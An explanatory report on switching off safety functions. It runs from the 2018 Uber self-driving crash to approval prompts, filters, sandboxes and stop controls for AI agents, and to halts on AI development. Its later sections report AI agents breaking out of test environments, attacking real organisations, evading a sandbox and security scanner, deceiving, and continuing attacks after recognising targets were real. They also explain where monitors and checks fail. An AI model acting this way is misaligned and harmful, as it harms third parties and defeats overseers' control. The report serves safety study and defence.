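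An accidental abort is far more serious with a crew on board. If the abort system fired by mistake, it would bypass the escape system meant to save the crew and directly kill them (NASA, 2023). Designers of abort systems for uncrewed rockets had concentrated on making sure that the systems fire when needed. For crewed flights, NASA kept the abort system but requires that even two faults together not set it off.

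The owner of a factory robot can't use the rocket rule to justify disconnecting the emergency stop. As long as the robot can move and people can reach it, stopping it may prevent an injury.

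## Disabling one safety function because another is said to replace it

A developer may agree that a safety function is necessary and still switch it off because another function is supposed to do the same job. Uber's self-driving unit did this with the emergency braking built into its Volvo test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. On the evening of 18 March, it was driving itself at about 44 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat, when Elaine Herzberg walked her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The times below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

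| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, always outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
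| 1.2 | The software registers a bicycle fully in the car's path, which makes this an emergency, and starts a one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't calculate that she was crossing. It treated her as an object standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber's design also didn't account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although its operators regularly encountered them and trained for them.

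Uber expected the operator to make up for such failures by watching both the road and the software, keeping her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and taking over in an emergency. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet, a job that a second person in the car had done until the autumn of 2017. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

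An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, and Herzberg's crossing there while impaired by drugs.

### What Uber switched off, and its reasons

Volvo's forward collision warning alerts a driver to an obstacle ahead, and its automatic emergency braking slows or stops the car if the driver doesn't react. In this car, both systems could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and both were active whenever a person was driving. They turned off automatically when Uber's experimental software took over, an arrangement Volvo had made possible.

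Fortune (2018) reported Uber's early explanation that switching off the braking would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake at once, so running both could be more dangerous than running either one alone.

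Uber's software had its own emergency function, but the developers restricted it to avoid nuisance stops. If preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software waited one second while it checked whether the danger was real. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her. If the danger remained, the car braked only if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. It never braked hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

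False braking is a hazard because the driver behind may not stop in time. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in the previous 18 months or so, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the Uber car. NTSB doesn't report how many of those 25 followed a sudden stop, but they make the developers' concern understandable. NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development.

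These are good reasons for not running both braking systems together, but they don't justify driving at 44 mph on a public road with neither fully working. Uber could have solved the radar problem first, or kept the car at low speed until it had. The delay is also hard to defend under the rule for weighing nuisance stops, because being hit from behind usually does much less harm than hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph. The car had rear-facing sensors, so the developers could at least have dropped the delay when nobody was following.

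In this crash, though, the one-second delay probably mattered less than it seems. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to their limit, and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from NTSB's figures suggests that braking immediately at that rate would still have left an impact speed of over 30 mph. The software's late recognition of Herzberg and the limit on how quickly the brakes could build up mattered at least as much as the delay.

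### When one function can replace another

A safety function is useful only if it responds to the danger, does so before anyone is hurt, and does so nearly every time. A replacement has to do the same. It also has to work when other things have gone wrong, since that is when people need it. And because the people at risk would pay for a wrong guess, someone has to check all this beforehand. A developer can therefore switch off the old function only if the replacement:

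1. covers the same hazards
2. acts in time
3. is at least as reliable
4. doesn't fail from the same cause as the protection it backs up
5. has demonstrably met the other four conditions before the old function goes off.

The test applies both to a scanner that replaces a gate and to an automatic check that replaces an AI agent's approval prompt. At Tempe, Uber's braking software and the operator were supposed to replace Volvo's safety functions.

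Uber's software did not cover the same hazards as Volvo's system. Volvo's system would brake to soften a collision it couldn't prevent, but Uber's would not. An attentive operator could respond to anything she could see, so in theory she covered the hazards that Uber's software did not.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its brakes would have acted 1.4 seconds before. Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for anyone to respond, so the operator could have acted in time only if she had noticed the danger herself.

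In the simulation, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations, mostly because slowing the car gave Herzberg time to get past. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The car was also travelling at the system's upper limit for pedestrians, 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's functions might not have saved Herzberg, but they would very probably have made the impact much slower.

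People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. Uber had evidence of the problem in its own cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, even though it checked the videos infrequently and usually after someone had reported a colleague. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine, but it doesn't seem to have considered what those cases implied for a braking system that depended on the operator's attention.

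**Shared causes.** This is where the replacement was weakest. Uber's emergency braking used the same picture of the road as its normal driving. When the software misclassified Herzberg, the car failed to slow down for her, and for the same reason it failed to recognise the emergency until it was too late. Volvo's system had its own radar and camera, so an error in Uber's software wouldn't have affected it. (The radar interference could have, which is why Uber had to fix that before it could run both.)

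The operator wasn't independent of the software either. She had completed the route 73 times with the computer driving, and each uneventful trip gave her another reason to stop watching. But the developers had restricted the software's braking, assuming she would be watching.

Before the crash, nobody seems to have shown that Uber's software and the operator together worked as well as Volvo's safety functions. Uber had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road tests. A test like Thatcham's, with a dummy crossing at night, would have revealed the late braking without endangering anyone.

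Failing any one of these conditions is enough to rule out a replacement, so the operator was at best a compensating measure, which a chemical plant would allow only under a permit and for a limited time. Under the definitions used here, Uber defeated Volvo's braking, even though Volvo helped arrange this.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018. In those nine months, it removed the interference by moving its radars to another frequency, and it worked with Volvo on a rule for which braking command takes priority. Volvo's warning and braking systems then stayed on while Uber's software was driving.

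Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, and quadrupled the maximum rate at which braking could build up. By the same rough calculation, braking that built up at the new rate from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. The software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

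In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped the delay, but it was then testing only at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms in traffic at 45 mph.

### What a second layer is worth

Developers sometimes argue that a good system doesn't need a backup. Suppose one layer of protection misses 1 danger in 100 and another misses 1 in 50. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss the same danger is:

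1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000

Now suppose that a tenth of the better layer's misses have a cause that also defeats the other layer, such as glare that blinds two cameras. Out of 100,000 dangers, the better layer misses 1,000. The other layer also misses 100 of these because of the shared cause. Of the remaining 900, it misses its usual 1 in 50, or 18. Both layers therefore miss 118 of the 100,000 dangers, or about 1 in 850.

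| Protection | Missed out of 100,000 dangers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The better layer alone | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both layers, independent | 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Both layers, with a shared cause in 10% of the better layer's misses | 118 | About 1 in 850 |
| The same, with a backup that otherwise misses only 1 in 500 | 102 | About 1 in 980 |
| Both original layers, with a shared cause in 1% of the better layer's misses | 30 | About 1 in 3,400 |

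Even with the shared cause, the backup prevents almost 90% of the misses, so an imperfect second layer is worth keeping. But making the backup ten times more reliable hardly helps, because most of the remaining misses come from the shared cause. An engineer with a limited budget should probably spend it on a different type of sensor rather than a better version of the same one.

For the same reason, testing each layer separately can give misleading results. An engineer who measures failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 may multiply them without ever seeing the cases in which both layers fail. She has to test the layers together, in conditions that might defeat both. If the backup is a human, those conditions include the third hour of a quiet shift, when attention may have lapsed.

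### Detectors that learn from examples

The equivalence test is harder to apply if the replacement uses machine learning. The main guidance is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, whose full text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report divides AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, but Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out in January 2024. Deep learning models, which most modern detectors use, are more likely to fall into Class II or III.

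A learned detector has no written specification. Its developers choose examples to train it on, and it can't learn what isn't in them. To find out whether it covers the same hazards as a light curtain, an engineer has to check whether the data include people who are crouching, carrying boxes or pushing bicycles, and then whether the detector learned to recognise them. Anyone who read the design of Uber's self-driving system could have noticed that it made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but probably only testing would have revealed that it kept switching between "vehicle" and "bicycle".

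An engineer needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss to be 95% confident that a detector misses no more than 1 person in 10,000. Trips without an encounter don't count toward that total. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but most of those trips probably involved nobody crossing in front of the car at night.

The engineer may also have to repeat the tests after each update, because extra training examples for one hazard can change how a learned model responds to others. In conventional software, developers can usually add a protective measure and test it separately. Conditions at the site can also drift from the training data, for example when staff get new work clothes.

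Training data can be a shared cause of failure too. Developers often test one model by comparing its answers with another's. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this comparison is unlikely to reveal situations missing from the training data if both models were trained on the same data. If that data has no examples of a person pushing a bicycle, both models may give the same wrong answer. Even a backup detector from another supplier may have the same gaps as the original if both suppliers bought the same data.

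It therefore makes a big difference whether a learned detector replaces a safety function or is added to one. If a factory installs a camera that slows a robot when someone approaches, and keeps the light curtain that stops the robot, the curtain still protects anyone the camera misses. The guidance has a separate category for AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure isn't critical. If the factory removes the curtain, the camera becomes the safety function, and somebody has to prove that it is good enough.

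A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is planned. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, on which work began in May 2024, is to contain requirements, whereas the current ISO/IEC report only gives information. The comment period on a committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

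If a detector counts as a self-evolving safety component under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must examine it before it is sold in the EU, which helps with the fifth condition. But the assessor examines it only as a product, so the employer still has to show that the detector can replace the light curtain on a particular robot, with that site's lighting, dust and staff.

The safest way to collect this evidence is to run the detector for several months while the curtain still stops the robot. Whenever someone breaks the beams and the detector doesn't react, the employer learns of a failure without anyone getting hurt. The comparison can't reveal dangers that the curtain also misses. The employer has to decide in advance how many failures would rule the detector out.

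## Switching off an AI agent's prompts, filters and stop controls

Letting software approve an AI agent's actions instead of a person is also a replacement, like a camera in place of a light curtain.

Suppose a programmer has an agent repairing her company's billing system, and she must approve each command at a prompt before it runs. By mid-afternoon she has clicked "yes" a hundred times and wants the prompts to stop. The rules for machines can help her decide whether to turn them off, as long as she compares each control with the corresponding machine part.

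### Which control does which job

| Control on an AI agent | Nearest machine part | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Interlock on a gate | The risky step can't start until a condition holds |
| Output filter, often a second AI model that reads what the agent produces | Protective device, such as a light curtain | It blocks the dangers it detects and lets everything else pass |
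| Isolated test environment, or sandbox | Fence | It confines the damage to what is inside |
| Shutdown control | Emergency stop | A person can end the run with one action |

The shutdown control should work for as long as the agent can act, like the emergency stop on a robot. Users still need the prompts, because an agent can run dozens of commands while its user is away.

### Where the comparison fails

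Engineers can measure how quickly a robot arm stops and can usually find out how often a gate switch fails, but hardly anyone has such figures for AI agents. A programmer can count the approval prompts she gets, but she doesn't know how many of the commands she approved did damage, since a harmful command may look like ordinary work until somebody notices a missing file. Without a demand rate or a failure rate, she can't calculate the risk of running the agent for an hour without prompts.

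A robot arm reaches two or three metres, so a fence can surround it. What an AI agent can affect depends on its passwords, its network connection and which other software acts on its output. If a billing agent can send email, its mistakes can reach every customer.

Stopping a robot usually ends the danger, but ending an AI agent's process doesn't recall incorrect invoices it has already sent or cancel jobs it has started on other computers. Stopping can also cause harm. If the agent is halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may be in neither. Reaching a safe state may require finishing or reversing the move first, much as a humanoid robot may have to kneel before its power goes off.

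People also mistake instructions for controls. During a code freeze, a programmer can tell the agent in writing that nobody may change the software. But that instruction is only a warning sign, which belongs to the last of the three steps for reducing risk. It doesn't stop an agent that misreads which changes the freeze covers. Withdrawing the agent's permission to write to the database would work more like a locked gate.

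### How people treat approval prompts

The most detailed figures on how often users approve prompts come from Anthropic, an AI developer that wants its customers to see fewer prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company announced that an automatic check would approve or block its programming agent's risky commands unless the user chose otherwise. Users approve 97% of prompts, according to the announcement. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

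People can approve nearly every command and still be reading each one carefully. If one command in 2,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.95% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But they may reject plans just because they want the work done differently, which wouldn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

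The settings people choose are better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether.

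Users seem to approve an agent's actions automatically more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a commentary on the study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. People who find an agent untrustworthy probably stop using it before then, which may explain some of the increase.

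Whether switching off the prompts defeats a safeguard depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against skipping them outside isolated environments. Running without prompts is an operating mode the designer provided if the agent is in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable, but it is equivalent to taping a machine's gate switch if the agent is on a laptop that can reach the billing database. The figures don't show how many sessions without prompts were of each kind.

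### A test with 1,053 reviewers

To test how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers. They worked with the agent on programming tasks in a test environment, without knowing what the study measured. In each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

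The testers had no code of their own to lose, so 13.6% may understate the rate for someone who looks after her own billing system. This is less of a problem for the decline within a session, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It says business customers who use the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes.

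In the published counts, tired reviewers caught six of the 116 commands that the software check let through. That is about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall, so reviewers were less likely to catch these commands than others. Using both the check and the reviewers would have raised the share caught from 89% to 89.6%. Keeping every prompt as a backup would therefore add little protection if users approve out of habit.

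### The case for fewer prompts

Suppose the programmer's agent triggers 200 prompts a day and one action in 2,000 is harmful. That makes one harmful action every ten days. The shares caught in this table are illustrative, and the agent works every day of the year:

| Who reviews the actions | Share caught | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 36 or 37 a year, or one every 10 days |
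| A person who consents by habit | One fifth | About 29 a year, or one every 12.5 days |
| An automatic check | Four fifths | About 7 a year, or one every 50 days |
| A careful person | 19 in 20 | About 2 a year, or one every 200 days |

The careful person does best, but at a minute per prompt she would spend more than three hours a day reviewing commands, and few people will do that for long. For someone who already approves commands out of habit, the automatic check looks much better than the prompts.

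The advantage disappears if the agent takes many more actions. Without interruptions it can work through the night, and if it takes 800 actions a day instead of 200, about 29 harmful ones a year get past the check, as many as the inattentive human let through before. Anthropic promotes the automatic check partly because it allows longer runs, so the operator should expect the number of actions to rise.

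The harmful actions that get through may also be worse than those the check catches. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 risky actions from its own staff's sessions, all of which went further than the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. An approval prompt is meant to establish whether the user agrees.

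The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but he notes that an 89% success rate still lets 11% through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic reports that in an outside test, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newer models with the check on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with no prompts and no check, so the test mostly shows that the models resisted these attacks themselves and can't show how much the check contributed.

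### What to measure before the swap

The five conditions for replacing one safety function with another also apply here. For the billing agent, that means measuring:

- how often the agent attempts something harmful in this company's work, and how many actions it will take once the prompts are gone
- what share of harmful actions the check and the present reviewers each miss, on the same actions
- how much damage the missed actions can do, and whether anyone can reverse it
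- how often the check blocks harmless work.

To be 95% confident that a check misses no more than one harmful action in 100, the company would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. If real harmful actions occur once every ten days, that would take more than eight years. The company can get an answer within weeks by planting fake dangerous commands, as in the study with the paid testers, though these may be easier to recognise than real mistakes.

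Anthropic gives the check the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful. This is a sensible precaution against the agent and the check failing for the same reason, but the check is still an AI model from the same company and may make some of the same mistakes. False alarms seem to be a smaller problem, because the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the job, and after three blocks in a row it has to ask the user.

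The evidence supports the swap for routine programming by users who approve nearly everything, but Anthropic says the check can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The programmer could use the check for ordinary commands and keep a prompt for anything that changes the live billing database. She would be more likely to read three prompts a day than 200.

### Tests with the filters off

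AI developers sometimes switch off their filters to find out what a model can do, which is as legitimate a reason as the robot technician's need to watch her gripper move. A filter that blocks attacks would hide how good the model is at attacking, and people might then release the model with too little protection.

An agent working at full capability isn't under the reduced-risk conditions that a machine needs when its safeguard is off, so its containment has to provide more of the protection. That containment failed in three sets of tests that came to light in July 2026.

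| | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection that was off | The developers' filters against cyberattacks | Filters and the usual monitoring for misuse | Filters, the instructions used in the public product, and automatic review of actions |
| Internet access | Open by decision | Open by mistake | Closed, apart from an internal service for installing software |
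| Monitoring of the tests | General security monitoring only | No effective real-time monitoring | General security monitoring, but not the company's monitors for AI reasoning |
| How staff noticed | A security alert | A review of old test records | A security alert, eight days after the break-in began |

### Open internet at the UK AI Security Institute

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it.

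AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It hadn't told them to leave outside systems alone, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. In some runs, a faulty task description also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. A good time to revisit it would have been 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its own incident, four days before the first of these actions.

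Staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but this didn't remove the material that the agents had left on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Later agents had already found and reused some of it. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove it and contact the people affected.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, contained unsanctioned actions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and warns against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions. But an operator can't assume the demand rate will be low just because most runs go well.

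### A false belief about the fence at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a different mistake. The company's prompt told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test environment. In six runs, the agents broke into the systems of three real organisations.

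The sentence in the prompt did not stop the agents, and it may have made things worse. The agents had been told to attack targets in a simulation, so they mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. One model stopped when the evidence showed that its target was real, but an older model identified its target as real and continued. A safety function should therefore not depend on the model stopping by itself.

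In one case, software that an agent had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One system belonged to a security company that the agent hadn't targeted, and the agent then used passwords from that system to get further into the company's network. The people affected had never heard of the test, whereas a robot behind a broken fence can hurt only people who come within its reach.

The first incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. Only six runs were bad, about one in 23,500, so a person who read a thousand records at random would probably have found none of them. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped. It would also have helped, and been much simpler, to try opening a website from inside the test environment before the first run.

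Anthropic defends testing without the usual filters, but says it is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." The machine rules lead to the same conclusion, except that someone must also verify the containment before switching off the protection.

### An alert that didn't stop the run at OpenAI

OpenAI's sandboxes isolated its AI agents less than the company had thought. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software, which was connected to the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

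The filters were off so that the tests could measure the models' full capabilities. That doesn't explain why OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and alert staff to trouble, weren't running. They don't block anything, so they should have little effect on the measurement. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it improved them knowing what had happened, so that estimate is probably generous.

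OpenAI also had a chance to stop the run. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but, according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI took the software service offline on 5 July, after it had failed, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

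The rule for nuisance stops would have favoured stopping on 27 June, even though the decision was harder then than it looks now. Ending a test early wastes computing time and annoys researchers, but it hurts nobody.

OpenAI has since clarified who may stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement, because staff must now act even when they are unsure. Half an hour is still a long time for an agent, given what happened within an hour in Anthropic's case. OpenAI says it wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic.

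Its report also suggests that the choice of task affects the demand rate. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the break-in over a channel they weren't supposed to have. AISI's faulty task descriptions suggest the same. An operator who switches off the filters should therefore check that the agent can finish the task by permitted means, or can give up.

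### The stop control in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under paragraph 4(e), the people overseeing a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". If an agent is moving customer records, a stop button that leaves half of them missing would arguably not comply.

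The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people. A deployer that disconnects the stop control would probably breach both duties. The Act is less strict than the emergency stop standard for machines because it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

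Under the July 2026 changes, the rule applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. This group of products no longer includes machinery.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rule as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Developers update their agents often, so few will probably stay exempt for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

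Many agents will never fall under Article 14. An agent that repairs billing software isn't high-risk just because it can delete a database. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have covered the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic even if it had been in force. AISI's tests took place in Britain, outside the EU.

### The NIST framework

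The American counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. NIST, the US standards institute, published it in January 2023. One of its recommended outcomes, MANAGE 2.4, is that organisations have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and that people know who is responsible for doing so. Another, GOVERN 1.7, covers taking systems out of service without increasing risk.

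The framework is broader than Article 14 because it isn't limited to high-risk uses. It also covers who has to act, which was the question that mattered on 27 June. But it doesn't set a required stopping time or level of reliability, so a company can claim to follow it with a shutdown control that takes an hour to work.

### Conditions an operator could adopt

No standard prescribes the following conditions for AI agents. They are inferences from machine practice, and nobody has shown how much risk they remove.

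1. **Keep the shutdown control working in every mode.** It should cut off the agent's network access and passwords as well as end its process, and the agent must not be able to change it. Someone should try it out before each long run.
2. **Switch off prompts or filters only behind a tested barrier.** A person should try to reach the internet and the company's live systems from inside the sandbox. A sentence in the prompt doesn't count as a barrier.
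3. **Reduce what the agent can damage.** It can work on copies of the data, with passwords that expire and a limit on the number of actions per hour. This comes closest to running a robot at reduced speed.
4. **Keep monitoring on when filters are off.** Someone has to be on duty who can stop the run without asking permission. If monitoring fails, the run stops.
5. **Keep a human decision for actions that nobody can reverse.** The programmer would still approve deletions, payments and messages to customers.
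6. **Decide beforehand which alerts end the run.** If staff can't explain such an alert within a set time, they stop first and investigate afterwards.
7. **Give every bypass an owner, a reason and an end.** The prompts should return automatically with the next session. If people keep switching them off for the same task, the operator should change the task or the prompts.
8. **Test the safeguard after switching it back on.** A planted dangerous command shows whether a filter works again. The operator also has to look for accounts, files and running jobs that the agent left on other systems, because restoring the filter doesn't remove them.

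People will resist the third condition most, because an agent with access to everything gets more done. If the work needs that access, as it may for the live billing database, the operator should leave the prompts on.

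## Lifting a halt on an AI system

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work in 2026, mostly after AI agents got out of their test environments. A halt stops the training, testing or release of an AI system until the company has met certain conditions. A model that isn't running can't break into anything, so a company that lifts a halt gives up a protection, much as a supervisor does by bypassing a gate switch.

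ISO requires that a person end a machine's emergency stop deliberately, and that doing so not restart the machine. It also makes sense to wait until the danger has gone, because otherwise it will return when the machine restarts.

The same rules suit a halt on an AI system. A named person should end it on the basis of evidence rather than on a set date. A time limit is useful for a bypass because protection returns when the bypass expires, whereas letting a halt expire would remove protection. Lifting the halt should permit training, but each run should still need its own decision to start.

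Before a halt on an AI system is lifted, someone has to show that its cause is gone. No test for a model is as simple as simulating a high liquid level in a tank and checking that the pump stops.

### The halts and how they ended

Most of the training halts involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. Models often run commands and use other software during this training, so a training run can lead to the same kind of break-in as a test can.

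The companies themselves decided on every halt and restart. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, but that review was separate from the restarts.

| What the company halted | Trigger | Length | What it did before resuming | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a model built for long tasks | The model got around its sandbox and a security scanner | Not stated; OpenAI announced the model's return on 20 July | New tests, more training, monitoring of whole sessions | None mentioned |
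| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that the coming Astra model had critical hacking skills | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | None mentioned |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller runs, new safety and security requirements | None mentioned |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October | Trial attacks on its own sandboxes, repairs, removal of internet access | METR and Redwood had not verified repairs to flaws from their separate review |
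| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception, and actions without permission | OpenAI dropped the release | Does not apply | None mentioned |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Break-ins during such tests | Not stated; over by 31 August | Safety practices for the outside testers | METR review of the incidents planned |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same | Several weeks; some still off on 31 August | A monitor that detects escape attempts, and manual reviews | The same |

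### Had the danger gone?

OpenAI tested its new safeguards most directly with the long-task model. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

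That judgement is debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the computing unit it was using, but the command timed out and had no effect. The damage might have been limited even if the command had run, but an assessor should rate such an action by what it could have done.

Replaying old failures shows only that the safeguards catch known kinds of failure. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it restored only limited access, with monitoring that could pause a session. This was a sensible way to end the halt, similar to restarting a repaired machine at low speed. The company reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

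But OpenAI didn't apply the lesson widely enough. It had learned that a persistent model will look for ways out of its sandbox, yet it ran the July cybersecurity tests without its monitors for model reasoning. Whoever lifts a halt should ask which other systems have the same weakness. Anthropic similarly spent the spring strengthening its security and monitoring, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

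**The August restart.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the largest training run would wait while the company trained at a smaller scale, validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the new safety and security requirements as the reason for restarting. It also reports a test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

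This is a large improvement, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tests it ran. If it ran 100, a model that attacks 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. A long training run gives a model far more than 100 opportunities to attack.

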